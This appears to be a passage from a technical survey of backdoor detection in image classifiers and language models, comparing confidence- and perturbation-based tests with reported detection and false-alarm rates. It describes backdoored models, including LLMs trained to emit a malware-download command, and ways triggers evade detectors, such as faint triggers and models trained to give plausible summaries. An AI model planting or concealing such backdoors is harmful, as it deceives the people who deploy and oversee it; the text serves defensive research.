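IBD-PSC also raises false alarms on networks without a backdoor, which matters to a defender who doesn't know whether a network has one. On these networks, it flagged 2% to 3% of clean images on CIFAR-10, about 0.3% on the ImageNet subset and 6% to 7% on traffic signs. Hou and colleagues attribute the higher rate on traffic signs to simpler images, which the network overfits. The test also needs five extra predictions per image. The defender can run them in parallel, which takes more memory, or one after the other, which takes more time.

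### Clean images of the target class

If a perturbation pushes clean images towards the target class, clean images that already belong to that class may keep their label, just as triggered images do. An overall false rejection rate (FRR) can hide this, since the target class is only a tenth of a balanced ten-class test set. Hou and colleagues measured the rate separately on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
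|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blend | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| BATT | 57.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |

SCALE-UP flagged more than half of the clean target-class images in every case, even though the defender used clean images to adjust the scores. IBD-PSC did much better except against WaNet, where it rejected more than two thirds of the clean target-class images, although the rate over a balanced test set would be only about 14%.

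The low rates in the other rows are good for the defender but hard to reconcile with the theorem. If amplification sent everything to the target class, clean images of that class would keep their label and the test would flag them. Instead, Hou and colleagues found that the predicted label of these images changed to a class that is difficult for the network, such as "cat". They call this unexpected and leave the cause to future work.

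The toy model offers one possible reason. Its target-class image starts on the ship side of the centre, so amplification first moves it through the ship region. At a total amplification of 11.4, it would return to the target class with near-certainty. If it had started at −1 instead of 1, it would never have left the target class, and the test would have flagged it. Whether a real image passes may similarly depend on where it starts and how far the amplification moves it.

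Using probabilities instead of labels also reduces false alarms. In the BadNets test, the standard version of IBD-PSC, which uses probabilities, flagged 1.9% of clean images from non-target classes, while a version that only counted how many copies kept the original label flagged 9.8%. For clean target-class images under WaNet, the standard version still flagged 69.2%, compared with 81.4% for the label-counting version.

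### A faint trigger that IBD-PSC misses

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a clean-label trigger that alternately brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels by up to 10 steps out of 255. Stamping it on 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.7%.

IBD-PSC detected 2.7% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 5.15% of the clean ones, so a flagged image was less likely to be triggered than an unflagged one. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the rates were 1.5% and 1.98%. As the amplification increased, confidence in the original label fell in much the same way on triggered and clean images.

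The trigger therefore determines the prediction on ordinary inputs but no longer does so after amplification. Clean-label poisoning alone does not explain this, since IBD-PSC had AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.980 against two other clean-label attacks. The number of poisoned samples may matter more. At the lowest poisoning rate Hou and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, 0.5% or 250 images, IBD-PSC still had an AUROC of 0.955 against a patch trigger. Yang and colleagues used fewer than a tenth as many poisoned images and a much fainter trigger. They tested IBD-PSC only with this combination, so it is unclear whether the small number of images or the faint trigger makes the test fail.

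### Switching off neurons at random

Networks normally use dropout only during training, but a defender can leave it on at prediction time and observe how much the predictions change. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this in *PSBD* to find poisoned samples in a training set. They expected a network to be less uncertain about poisoned samples, because triggers are easy to learn.

Their pilot study used a common measure of uncertainty, the standard deviation of the leading class's probability over several predictions with dropout. On CIFAR-10, this uncertainty was clearly lower for BadNets samples than for clean ones, but for WaNet samples it sometimes matched or exceeded the clean value.

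It also failed for Adaptive-Blend at a poisoning rate of 1%. This attack blends a faint image into some training images and relabels them, then blends the same image into an equal number of others that keep their correct labels. The uncertainty on the poisoned samples was slightly higher than on clean training samples. Also multiplying the pixel values by 3, as in SCALE-UP, did not solve the problem.

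For the prediction-shift score, the researchers then looked at how dropout changed the network's predicted labels. In backdoored networks, dropout often moved clean samples to another class, usually the target class on CIFAR-10. At a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of the predictions for clean samples changed, but almost none of those for poisoned samples did.

PSBD measures this as the drop in the probability of the originally predicted class $c$:

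$$\text{PSU}(x) = p_c(x) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_c^{(i)}(x)$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability without dropout, and $p_c^{(i)}(x)$ is the probability in the $i$-th of $k$ predictions with dropout. The researchers used three such predictions in their study of label changes. A low score suggests a poisoned sample.

An example with two classes shows why this can work when the standard deviation does not:

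| Sample | Probability of original class without dropout | With dropout | Standard deviation | Prediction-shift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.93 |
| Poisoned | 0.99 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.95 | 0.016 | 0.02 |

Dropout moves the clean sample to the other class every time, so its three predictions under dropout agree closely and their standard deviation is low. The prediction-shift score detects the move because it compares these predictions with the original one.

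Li and colleagues propose that dropout shifts predictions on clean images because training leaves some paths through the network biased towards particular classes. Without dropout, a clean image has enough distinctive features to overcome this bias. Dropout removes many of those features, so the bias determines the prediction. In their account, a trigger creates a particularly strong path to the target class, so clean images that lose their features tend to be classified as that class. Poisoned samples are already classified that way, and enough of the path survives dropout to keep their predictions the same.

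As evidence, the researchers compared a clean image with its triggered version. Their features in the last convolutional layer looked very different without dropout and almost identical with it. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because any process that pushed both images to the same class might have a similar effect.

A bias can also exist without a backdoor. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, about 60% of the training samples whose predicted label changed moved to the same class. On Tiny ImageNet, backdoored networks' predictions for clean samples shifted mostly to a class other than the target. PSBD can still work there because it only requires clean predictions to change and poisoned ones to stay the same.

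**Choosing the dropout rate.** At a low dropout rate no predictions change, and at a high rate all of them may. PSBD looks for a rate that changes about 80% of predictions on separate clean images and as few as possible, by comparison, on the training set. If 10% of the training samples are poisoned and their predictions never change, 72% of predictions on the training set change, a gap of 8 percentage points. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the gap is only 0.8 points, which is about the size of the random error with the 2,500 clean images used for CIFAR-10. The choice of rate is therefore less reliable when few samples are poisoned.

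The defender sets the threshold so that a quarter of the clean images score below it, and so accepts in advance that the test will discard many clean samples.

Li and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of three datasets, with Adaptive-Blend at 1% or 2% poisoning and the others at 10%. Each cell gives the average share of poisoned samples found, followed by the share of clean samples flagged:

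| Dataset | PSBD | SCALE-UP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% / 13.6% | 89.9% / 24.4% | 68.9% / 10.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 95.5% / 19.2% | 45.4% / 33.8% | 61.4% / 9.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% / 12.1% | 72.2% / 25.1% | 53.8% / 9.5% |

The finished method succeeded where the pilot had failed. It found 98.2% of the samples poisoned by Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, but also wrongly flagged 18.4% of the clean ones. Its weakest result was 83.9%, for a clean-label attack on Tiny ImageNet.

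The false alarms may be concentrated in the target class. If clean samples drift towards that class, those already in it should stay there and get low scores. At 10% dirty-label poisoning, they make up about a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 samples. PSBD flagged 10.4% of the clean samples in the BadNets test, so it could have discarded nearly all the clean samples of the target class. Li and colleagues do not give the rate for each class.

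IBD-PSC can also screen a training set for poisoned samples. Hou and colleagues trained a network on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and applied the test to the training samples. In three attacks, it flagged all the poisoned samples and 6.6% to 8.1% of the clean ones.

### When do these tests reveal more than confidence?

A perturbation test needs several predictions per image, so it should reveal something that the original prediction does not. Kalita and Singh (2026, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*) studied whether it does for the related task of telling right predictions from wrong ones. They used six mild image changes, including a 2-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. They did not test backdoored networks, but part of their argument also applies to them.

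Let $m$ be the margin of the predicted class, and let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes that a perturbation causes in the logits. The label can change only if the fall in the leading logit and the rise in a rival logit add up to at least $m$. These are two entries of $\Delta$, so their sum is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the vector's length:

$$m \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

To change the label, the logits must move a distance of at least 3.5 if the margin is 5, and at least 15.6 if it is 22. Whether the label changes therefore depends on how far the logits move and on the margin, which the defender can calculate from the original logits. If right and wrong predictions with the same logits move in the same way, the perturbation gives the defender no further information for telling them apart.

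Kalita and Singh found something similar on clean data. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515. For convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, their consistency score had a lower AUROC than ordinary confidence (0.819 versus 0.876) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

The consistency score helped when the original confidence was distorted. Under four kinds of image noise, where confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38 on average, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. It also separated clean images from adversarial ones, which contain a small perturbation computed to cause a confident mistake. With the perturbation limited to 2 steps out of 255, the AUROC was 0.83 for consistency and 0.37 for confidence.

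Backdoors also distort confidence, but in the opposite direction from adversarial attacks. Adversarial predictions were unusually unstable under mild changes, whereas SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and PSBD flag unusually stable ones. A filter that rejected only unstable predictions would miss most strong triggers.

The same argument applies to telling triggered images from clean ones as to telling right predictions from wrong ones. A perturbation adds information only if triggered and clean images with the same original logits respond differently to it. If triggered images keep their predicted labels only because their margins are larger, a defender who can see the logits could use the margin directly and skip the extra predictions.

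Perturbation tests are more useful to a defender who sees less of the model's output. SCALE-UP needs only predicted labels, so it gives a defender who sees only labels new information even if it only estimates the margin. The same is true if the defender sees only rounded probabilities, which hide the differences between large margins.

IBD-PSC probably measures more than the margin. Multiplying all logits by 1.5 would raise confidence and leave every label unchanged, but IBD-PSC's amplification lowers confidence on clean images and changes most of their labels. The amplification must therefore change the logits relative to one another, and in most of the attacks tested this change was much smaller for triggered images.

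Hou et al. and Li et al. compared their methods with other backdoor defences, but not with the original confidence or margin, so their experiments don't show how much the perturbation adds. A direct test would pair each triggered image with a clean image of equal margin and check whether the perturbation still separates them.

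## How are triggered texts detected by changing their words?

A defender can test a text much like an image, by changing it and checking whether the prediction stays confident. STRIP overlays one image on another, but sentences can't be overlaid, so the defender has to replace, insert or delete words. Replacing words may delete the trigger, and many text classifiers have only two classes, which limits how much entropy can differ. RAP, a test from 2021, avoids both problems by inserting one specially prepared word and measuring how far confidence falls. It missed fewer than 1% of triggered texts in 13 of its 15 main experiments, but those experiments used only words and fixed sentences as triggers.

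### Why replacing words can hide the trigger

Replacing a trigger word removes it entirely, whereas blending a triggered image with another leaves a faint version of the trigger. Suppose a defender replaces 70% of the words in each copy of a clean text, and a ten-class classifier's predictions on these copies have an average entropy of 1.5 bits. If the text has a one-word trigger, the trigger survives in only 30% of the copies. If the classifier is almost certain about those copies and as uncertain about the rest as about copies of clean texts, the triggered text scores about 1.05 bits, which is hard to tell from a clean score.

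A longer trigger is easier to detect. If the trigger has ten words and any one of them activates the backdoor, only 0.7¹⁰ of the copies, or 2.8%, lose all ten. The score then falls to about 0.04 bits.

Replacing fewer words doesn't help tell triggered texts from clean ones. If 5% of the words are replaced, a one-word trigger survives in 95% of the copies, but a clean text also keeps nearly all its words, so the classifier stays confident about both.

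With two classes, entropy can't exceed 1 bit, compared with 3.32 bits for ten classes. The replacement words also often come from the same class as the text. A positive film review with words from another positive review is still positive, so the replacement shouldn't make the classifier less confident.

### STRIP with replaced words

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapted STRIP to text and sound under the name STRIP-ViTA. For each copy of an incoming text, the defender draws a clean text at random and ranks its words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in one text but rare in others. The defender then replaces 70% of the words in the copy, at random positions, with the highest-ranked words. The rest of the test is the same as for images, with 100 copies of each text.

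For two-class tasks, a modified version of the method takes all the replacement words from the class that the classifier did not predict. If the classifier labels a review positive, the new words come from negative reviews. A clean positive review then becomes a mixture of the two classes, and the classifier is less confident about it. On film reviews, this change raised the detection boundary at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 3% from 0.18 to 0.29 bits.

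The change may also help because a triggered review that the classifier labels positive is usually negative, so the new words agree with its real content. The classifier confidently predicts "positive" if the trigger survives and may confidently predict "negative" if it doesn't. Entropy is low in both cases, and STRIP's score doesn't measure disagreement between copies.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and on consumer complaints in ten categories. The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR):

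| Task and classifier | FAR at 5% FRR | FAR at 3% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, new words from both classes | 6.5% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Film reviews, new words from the opposite class | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| Complaints, recurrent network | 1.3% | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.1% |

The paper's abstract reports an average FAR of 1.1% for text at an FRR of 3%, but the average FAR of the three classifiers is 1.9%, even with the better choice of words for film reviews. Detection is also worse than for the study's image classifiers, where the FAR was 0% at an FRR of 1%.

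These triggers were easy to preserve. The film review trigger had seven words in a 100-word text, and the complaint trigger had ten words in a 150-word text. When the researchers tested triggers of 1 to 15 words, the FAR generally fell as the trigger got longer. The attack also needed more than one word to work well in that setting, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 69.9% for one word and 98.1% for two.

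In a model with ten triggers for ten different classes, a few clean complaints had extremely low entropy. Setting the false rejection rate (FRR) at 0.5% or 1% put the boundary among these outliers, so the false acceptance rate (FAR) became very high for some triggers. At an FRR of 5%, the FAR was below 3% for every trigger.

### How RAP tunes a word

*RAP* (robustness-aware perturbation; Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) inserts a word instead of replacing any. The defender chooses one class to protect, such as "not spam" in an email filter, because an attacker would probably want that prediction. The defender then tries to find a word that makes the model less sure of this class when the text is clean but has almost no effect when the text contains a trigger.

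The researchers found it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to find a single existing word that lowers the probability of every clean text by a controlled amount. The defender therefore creates this effect by picking a rare word and adjusting only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, predictions for texts without that word stay exactly the same.

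Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the protected class for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the chosen word. The drop caused by inserting it is

$$d(x) = p(x) - p(x + r)$$

The defender tunes the embedding on clean texts of the protected class to minimise the average of

$$\lambda \max(0,\; c_{\text{low}} - d(x)) + \max(0,\; d(x) - c_{\text{up}})$$

The constant $\lambda$ is normally 1, and Yang and colleagues set the lower bound to 0.1 and the upper bound to 0.3. With these values, a drop of 0.2 has no penalty, a drop of 0.04 has a penalty of 0.06, and a drop of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.2. The upper bound is there because a word that is too strong might also lower the probability on triggered texts.

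The defender sets the threshold using only the clean texts. For an FRR of 1%, it is the first percentile of their drops. If the threshold is negative, the defender raises $\lambda$ and tunes the word again.

The defender tests a new text only if the model assigns it to the protected class. The defender adds the word to the front of the text, where the model won't cut it off if the text is too long, and runs the model again. If the probability of the protected class falls by less than the threshold, the defender flags the text as triggered.

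### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier protects the class "positive", and the tuned word lowers that class's margin by 4 in every text. The threshold is 0.06.

| Text | Margin before | Probability before | Probability after | Drop | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive review | 5 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.262 | No |
| Very clear positive review | 7 | 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.047 | Yes, wrongly |
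| Negative review with a strong trigger | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.998 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Negative review with a weak trigger | 5 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.262 | No, wrongly |

The word lowers the margin by 4 points in all four rows. The classifier remains almost certain about the strongly triggered review because confidence saturates at large margins. In this simple model, RAP amounts to a threshold on the original margin, which the defender could presumably read directly. Yang and colleagues did not compare RAP with such a threshold.

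A real model may not respond equally to the trigger word in every text. The researchers argue that backdoor training teaches the model to ignore other words when the trigger is present. They compare this with adversarial training, which trains a model to keep its predictions when its training examples undergo small, deliberately harmful changes. In backdoor training, the trigger corresponds to the example and the surrounding text to the change. The comparison is loose, because adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst change, while backdoor training usually minimises the average loss over many texts.

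One experiment supports the idea that the text around a trigger hardly affects a backdoored classifier's output. Researchers inserted the trigger word "cf" into 200-word sequences of random words. Two backdoored classifiers, trained on product reviews with "positive" as the target class, classified at least 99.5% of these sequences as positive.

They also derive a condition under which a suitable word exists. Take a distance $b$ so small that no change of that size can push a clean text of another class across the decision boundary. If the trigger works on all such texts, the target class must keep a probability above one half within that distance, and this limits how steeply the probability can fall. A change of size $s$ can lower it by at most about

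$$\frac{2as}{b}$$

where $a$ is the highest probability on triggered texts minus ¼. With $a = 0.7$, $b = 0.5$ and $s = 0.05$, the limit is 0.14, so a word that lowers every clean text by more than 0.14 separates the two groups. The proof relies on a linear approximation. The researchers did not measure these quantities in their models, and argued instead that small changes that fool a model on almost any input are already known to exist.

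### RAP against STRIP and ONION

The experiments used BERT, a pretrained language model, on three sets of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and two sets of online comments (Twitter and Jigsaw). The protected class, which was also the attacker's target, was "positive" for reviews and "inoffensive" for comments. The attacker inserted a single rare word or neutral sentence, such as one about having visited a place with friends. In a variant called embedding poisoning, the attacker altered only the trigger word's embedding. Every attack had an ASR above 95%.

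Yang and colleagues compared RAP with STRIP's word replacement and with ONION. ONION measures a text's fluency with a separate language model and deletes words that make it less fluent, without using the classifier's confidence. The table averages the FARs over the datasets for each task, with thresholds set for an FRR of 1%:

| Task | Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Rare word | 13.4% | 5.3% | 0.07% |
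| Sentiment | Rare word, embedding poisoning | 24.1% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Sentiment | Sentence | 20.1% | 99.6% | 0.5% |
| Toxicity | Rare word | 41.8% | 39.9% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity | Rare word, embedding poisoning | 78.4% | 41.6% | 4.9% |
| Toxicity | Sentence | 56.3% | 96.1% | 0.06% |

RAP did worst against embedding poisoning on Jigsaw, where its FAR was 9.7%. Its FAR against the same attack on the other toxicity dataset was only 0.2%.

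STRIP did poorly even though the researchers reported its results at the best replacement rate for each attack and dataset. Finding that rate requires triggered texts, which a real defender wouldn't have. The researchers tried replacing 5% to 90% of the words, and the best rate ranged from 5% to 70%. They attribute the poor results to the single trigger, which replacement can easily remove. This may be only part of the reason in a two-class task, since a negative review that loses its trigger could still get a confident prediction. BERT may also have stayed confident on many clean texts.

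ONION fails on sentence triggers because a fluent sentence contains no word that stands out. It struggles with toxic comments because swear words can make a text less fluent by its measure, so it may delete the words that made the comment offensive. The classifier then labels the comment inoffensive, as the attacker wanted. Deleting more words can therefore make the defence worse. On Amazon reviews with a rare-word trigger, raising the allowed FRR from 1% to 5% increased ONION's FAR from 4.8% to 7.7%.

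RAP is also much cheaper once the model is in use. For an IMDB review of 229 words, the average length in the test set:

| Test | Work for each review |
|---|---|
| STRIP with 20 copies | 21 predictions |
| ONION | 230 fluency calculations and 1 prediction |
| RAP | 2 predictions |

The average tweet has 17 words, so ONION needs only 18 fluency calculations for it. As with images, STRIP is faster than you would expect from the number of copies it uses. In the STRIP-ViTA experiments, using 20 copies raised the time for a film review about fourfold, from 11.8 to 49.3 milliseconds. All three tests require some preparation on clean texts before deployment.

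RAP still worked in most cases after a user fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data. The researchers lowered the bounds to 0.05 and 0.2 because they expected a weaker backdoor. At an FRR of about 1%, the FAR ranged from 0% to 8.9% across six combinations of attack and dataset.

A defender who doesn't know which class to protect can tune a separate word for each class. The predicted class then determines which word to insert, so each text still needs only one extra prediction. RAP requires access to the model's embeddings, which a company that rents a model through an online service usually lacks. *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense* (Shaik, Ceron Viveros and Addluri, 2022) presents an attack designed to defeat RAP.

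### When the defender sees only labels

BBCaL, a test from 2024, makes a series of edited versions of a text, called counterfactuals, and measures how consistently the model predicts the same label for them. Like SCALE-UP for images, it uses the stability of the label as a substitute for confidence. It doesn't need embeddings or probabilities.

In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) compared BBCaL and several other tests on 7-billion-parameter language models used as classifiers. They poisoned Qwen2.5 and Mistral with four kinds of attack on five tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and news topics. At least 98.7% of triggered texts got the target label before any defence.

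BBCaL caught almost none of the triggered texts. In 15 of the 20 combinations of task and attack on Qwen, its AUROC was below 0.5, meaning it usually rated triggered texts as less suspicious than clean ones. The lowest AUROC was 0.068. Reversing the test would have raised it to 0.932 but worsened the results in the other five combinations, and a defender without triggered texts can't tell which direction is right.

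The threshold also caused a problem, because BBCaL's scores can take only a few values and many texts tie. Liu and Zou chose a threshold that should have rejected up to 5% of clean texts, and they rejected only texts that scored strictly above it. Because of ties at the threshold, BBCaL rejected no clean texts and practically no triggered ones. A different rule for ties might have caught a few more triggered texts, but with an AUROC below 0.5, the gain would be small.

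ONION detected some rare-word triggers, with an AUROC of 0.986 on classifying questions by type and 0.753 to 0.893 on the other tasks. On triggers that were natural sentences designed to be hard to notice, its AUROC was only 0.358 to 0.548. Asking the model for its reasoning and checking whether it supports the answer did not work reliably either.

The most successful test in the comparison was the researchers' own, which does not change the text at all. It asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measures how much of the summary's wording comes from the text. The score is

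$$1 - \max(G_{\text{words}},\, G_{\text{clause}})$$

where $G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the summary's content words that occur in the text, and $G_{\text{clause}}$ is the summary's similarity to the closest clause. A high score suggests a trigger. If a backdoor makes the model call a scathing review positive, the review may contain little that would support a summary to match. The defender sets a threshold for each predicted label using 256 clean texts.

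On Qwen, this test had an AUROC of at least 0.983 on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, news topics, the AUROC was 0.749 with the natural-sentence trigger, and half of the triggered articles still got the target label without being flagged. On Mistral, the same task and trigger gave an AUROC of 0.996, so the failure depends on the model as well as the trigger.

The test assumes that the attacker has not manipulated the summaries. When Liu and Zou also trained Qwen to give summaries that seemed to fit the news article, the AUROC fell to between 0.365 and 0.565. A longer procedure, which collects quotations and checks whether they alone lead to the same label, raised it to between 0.630 and 0.670. The comparison does not include RAP, which needs access that the defender lacks in this setting.

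### Syntax and style triggers

Some triggers are sentence structures or writing styles rather than particular words. In a syntax attack, the attacker rewrites sentences to follow a fixed template, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a short main clause. "The film bored me" might become "When I watched the film, I was bored." In a style attack, the attacker rewrites the text to sound like the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. Both kinds of trigger are spread over the whole text and can appear with different words each time.

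A test that looks for one odd word has none to find when the trigger is a sentence's syntax. Deleting "film" from the rewritten sentence leaves the template intact, and deleting "when" may not break it. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied ONION to a backdoored Llama model that generates text. On a set of chat conversations, ONION detected 54.2% of the inputs with rare-word triggers but only 7.1% of those with syntax triggers and 7.7% to 20.0% of those with style triggers. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, it detected under 4% of even the inputs with rare-word triggers, so those results provide little evidence about the effect of syntax or style.

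If the defender replaces 70% of the words at random, the sentence structure probably breaks in almost every copy. This removes the trigger along with the original meaning, so the classifier becomes as uncertain about a triggered text as about a clean one. Replacing only a few words may preserve the structure, but it also leaves clean texts recognisable to the classifier.

RAP should in principle be less affected, since it adds a word at the front and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest that their analysis also covers triggers that vary from text to text, but they did not test any. The added word could also disrupt a template that depends on how the sentence begins.

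### Models that generate text

A generative model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the defender can look at confidence over a whole sequence. The backdoors that Wang and colleagues study make a model write a fixed sentence, such as a command that downloads a malicious program. If 10% of 10,000 training samples contain this sentence, three epochs of training expose the model to it 3,000 times, but to each clean sample only three times. The model can then reproduce the sentence with near-certainty at every step, whereas an ordinary answer usually has points where several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard stops the model when more than 10 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. This adds almost no time, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. A target sentence of ten tokens or fewer is too short to trigger detection on its own.

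In the main tests on Llama, ConfGuard detected an average of 97.0% to 99.4% of the outputs containing the attacker's sentence, depending on the dataset, with average false alarm rates of 1.7% to 7.8%. Across three models and three target sentences, detection never fell below 83%, but false alarms reached 47% for DeepSeek on one set of multiple-choice questions and 60% for Qwen on another. The researchers suspect that Qwen was unusually confident in its answers because it had already trained on similar questions. Such a rule is sensitive to small differences in confidence. If each token independently had a 70% chance of exceeding 0.99, the 11 tokens starting at a given position would all exceed it 2% of the time, but with a 90% chance per token they would do so 31% of the time. Models might also be confident enough in code, quotations and standard phrases to produce long runs.

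A trigger can also be the length of the input alone. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give the target answer whenever the input has at least 90 tokens, then tested it with a version of STRIP that adds about 60 tokens of other text to each copy. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the average entropy was 1.04 bits, close to the 0.98 bits of a clean model. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, it was 0.01 bits, compared with 0.79 for the clean model. None of these inputs was long enough to activate the backdoor until the test added text. The low entropy therefore shows that the model is backdoored, but it would also make the defender reject harmless inputs. If the backdoor required an exact length, the added text could make the input too long and remove the signal. Replacing words, as in STRIP-ViTA, would keep the length roughly constant and might avoid both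 problems, but Wen and colleagues did not test it.

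## Can confidence reveal a backdoored model before any trigger is seen?

Confidence can sometimes reveal a backdoor in a finished model, but MM-BD, the test that uses it most directly, has done much worse in later studies than in the one that introduced it. A defender who has no triggered inputs has to probe the model with artificial ones and look for a class that the model predicts too readily. Tests for image classifiers have used optimised, noisy or distorted images, and random features. In language models, ordinary words can produce as much confidence as a trigger does.

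### Searching for the largest margin

MM-BD doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger. Wang and colleagues expect a backdoor to give its target class an unusually large margin somewhere in the input space, so for each class $c$ they search all possible images for the largest one:

$$r_c = \max_x \left[ g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \right]$$

The search needs no clean images. It starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the margin, within the valid range of pixel values. It can get stuck at a local peak, so the researchers run it from 30 random starts and keep the best result.

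The defender then checks whether the largest margin, $r_{\max}$, is an outlier. They fit a gamma distribution to the margins of the other classes and compute

$$p = 1 - H(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

where $H(r)$ is the share of the fitted distribution below $r$ and $K$ is the number of classes. If $p$ is below 0.05, the defender flags the model and names the class with the largest margin as the target. With ten classes, that margin has to exceed 99.4% of the fitted distribution. If the other nine margins average 20 with a standard deviation of 3, the boundary is about 28.

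In theory, this flags 5% of clean models, but in practice it flags more, partly because nine values are too few for a good fit. The fit also leaves out the largest margin even when the model is clean, so it probably underestimates how large a normal margin can be.

Wang and colleagues trained 30 clean models for each dataset and 30 backdoored ones for each attack, or 10 of each for Tiny ImageNet. The triggers were a faint chessboard, a single altered pixel, two kinds of patch and a blended patch. A detection counted only if the test also named the right target class:

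| Dataset | Attacks tested | Backdoored models detected, by attack | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 77% to 100% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 90% to 100% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 4 | 73% to 100% | 10% |

The CIFAR-100 row leaves out the chessboard and the blended patch because, outside CIFAR-10, the researchers compared detectors on only some of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the test detected 98% of backdoors with nine source classes and 85% of those with one. A stricter threshold of 0.005 removed the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but lowered the average detection rate from 91% to 82%.

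MM-BD also detected all 10 models with WaNet's warps and 8 of 10 with triggers that varied by image. It made no mistakes on 20 speech classifiers. On classifiers of 3D point clouds, it detected 7 of 10 backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 clean models. Wang and colleagues suggest that clean point-cloud models have natural patterns that act like triggers.

### Other causes of a large margin

A class with more training images than the others can have a large margin without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and examined the effect on clean CIFAR-10 models trained on 1,000 images from every class except "truck", which had more. Their detection test tolerated a moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. They think imbalance may also explain the false alarms on traffic signs. Developers often correct for imbalance by sampling small classes more often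 during training, but a defender who has only the finished model may not know whether they did.

The training objective can also give a clean model an extreme margin. The researchers trained another clean model with an extra reward for a large maximum margin in one class. Its accuracy was a normal 91.4%, yet its $p$-value was about $10^{-11}$. An honest developer would have no reason to train a model this way, but the result shows that an extreme margin does not prove there is a trigger.

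The outlier test struggles when every class is a target, as in an all-to-all attack, where each class has its own source class. All the margins are then large, so none stands out. The margins still separated target classes from the classes of clean models almost perfectly, but using them this way requires a fixed threshold, and setting one requires some knowledge of clean models' margins.

Later studies found much lower accuracy even for attacks with one target class. In tests by Yu, Yin and colleagues (*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, 2026), MM-BD detected 35.1% of 1,350 backdoored models and flagged 19.4% of 232 clean ones. An unsuitable threshold is unlikely to explain these results, because they retuned it for each combination of dataset and architecture. *ArcGen* (2025) reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.94 on ImageNet models, depending on the architecture.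 The winners of a contest on detecting backdoored models started from MM-BD, which was about 60% accurate according to *No Trust Issues Here* (2025). They improved it partly by searching over the network's internal features.

Yang (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, argues that a class's largest margin comes partly from its ordinary features and, for the target class, also from the trigger. A non-target class with very distinctive ordinary features can therefore have a margin that rivals the target class's. Yang uses a few clean images to identify each class's ordinary features and suppresses them during the search for the largest margin. This sharply reduces the margins of non-target classes, while the target class keeps the trigger's contribution.

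### A detector with a guarantee

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, describe a test that is guaranteed to detect certain backdoors. The defender takes one correctly classified image from each of the $K$ classes, adds random noise to it 1,024 times, and records how often the model predicts each class. They average these frequencies over the $K$ images. The highest average is the local dominant probability:

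$$s = \max_j \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\left[f(x_k + \epsilon) = j\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. It counts predicted labels and doesn't use softmax probabilities.

Suppose a model has four classes and the noise is mild. In a clean model, every noisy copy might keep its original label, so each class gets a quarter of the predictions and $s$ is 0.25. If a faint trigger exists, each image has a triggered version nearby, and noise may carry some copies into the region the trigger created. If 40% of the copies from the three other classes end up in the target class, $s$ rises to (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55.

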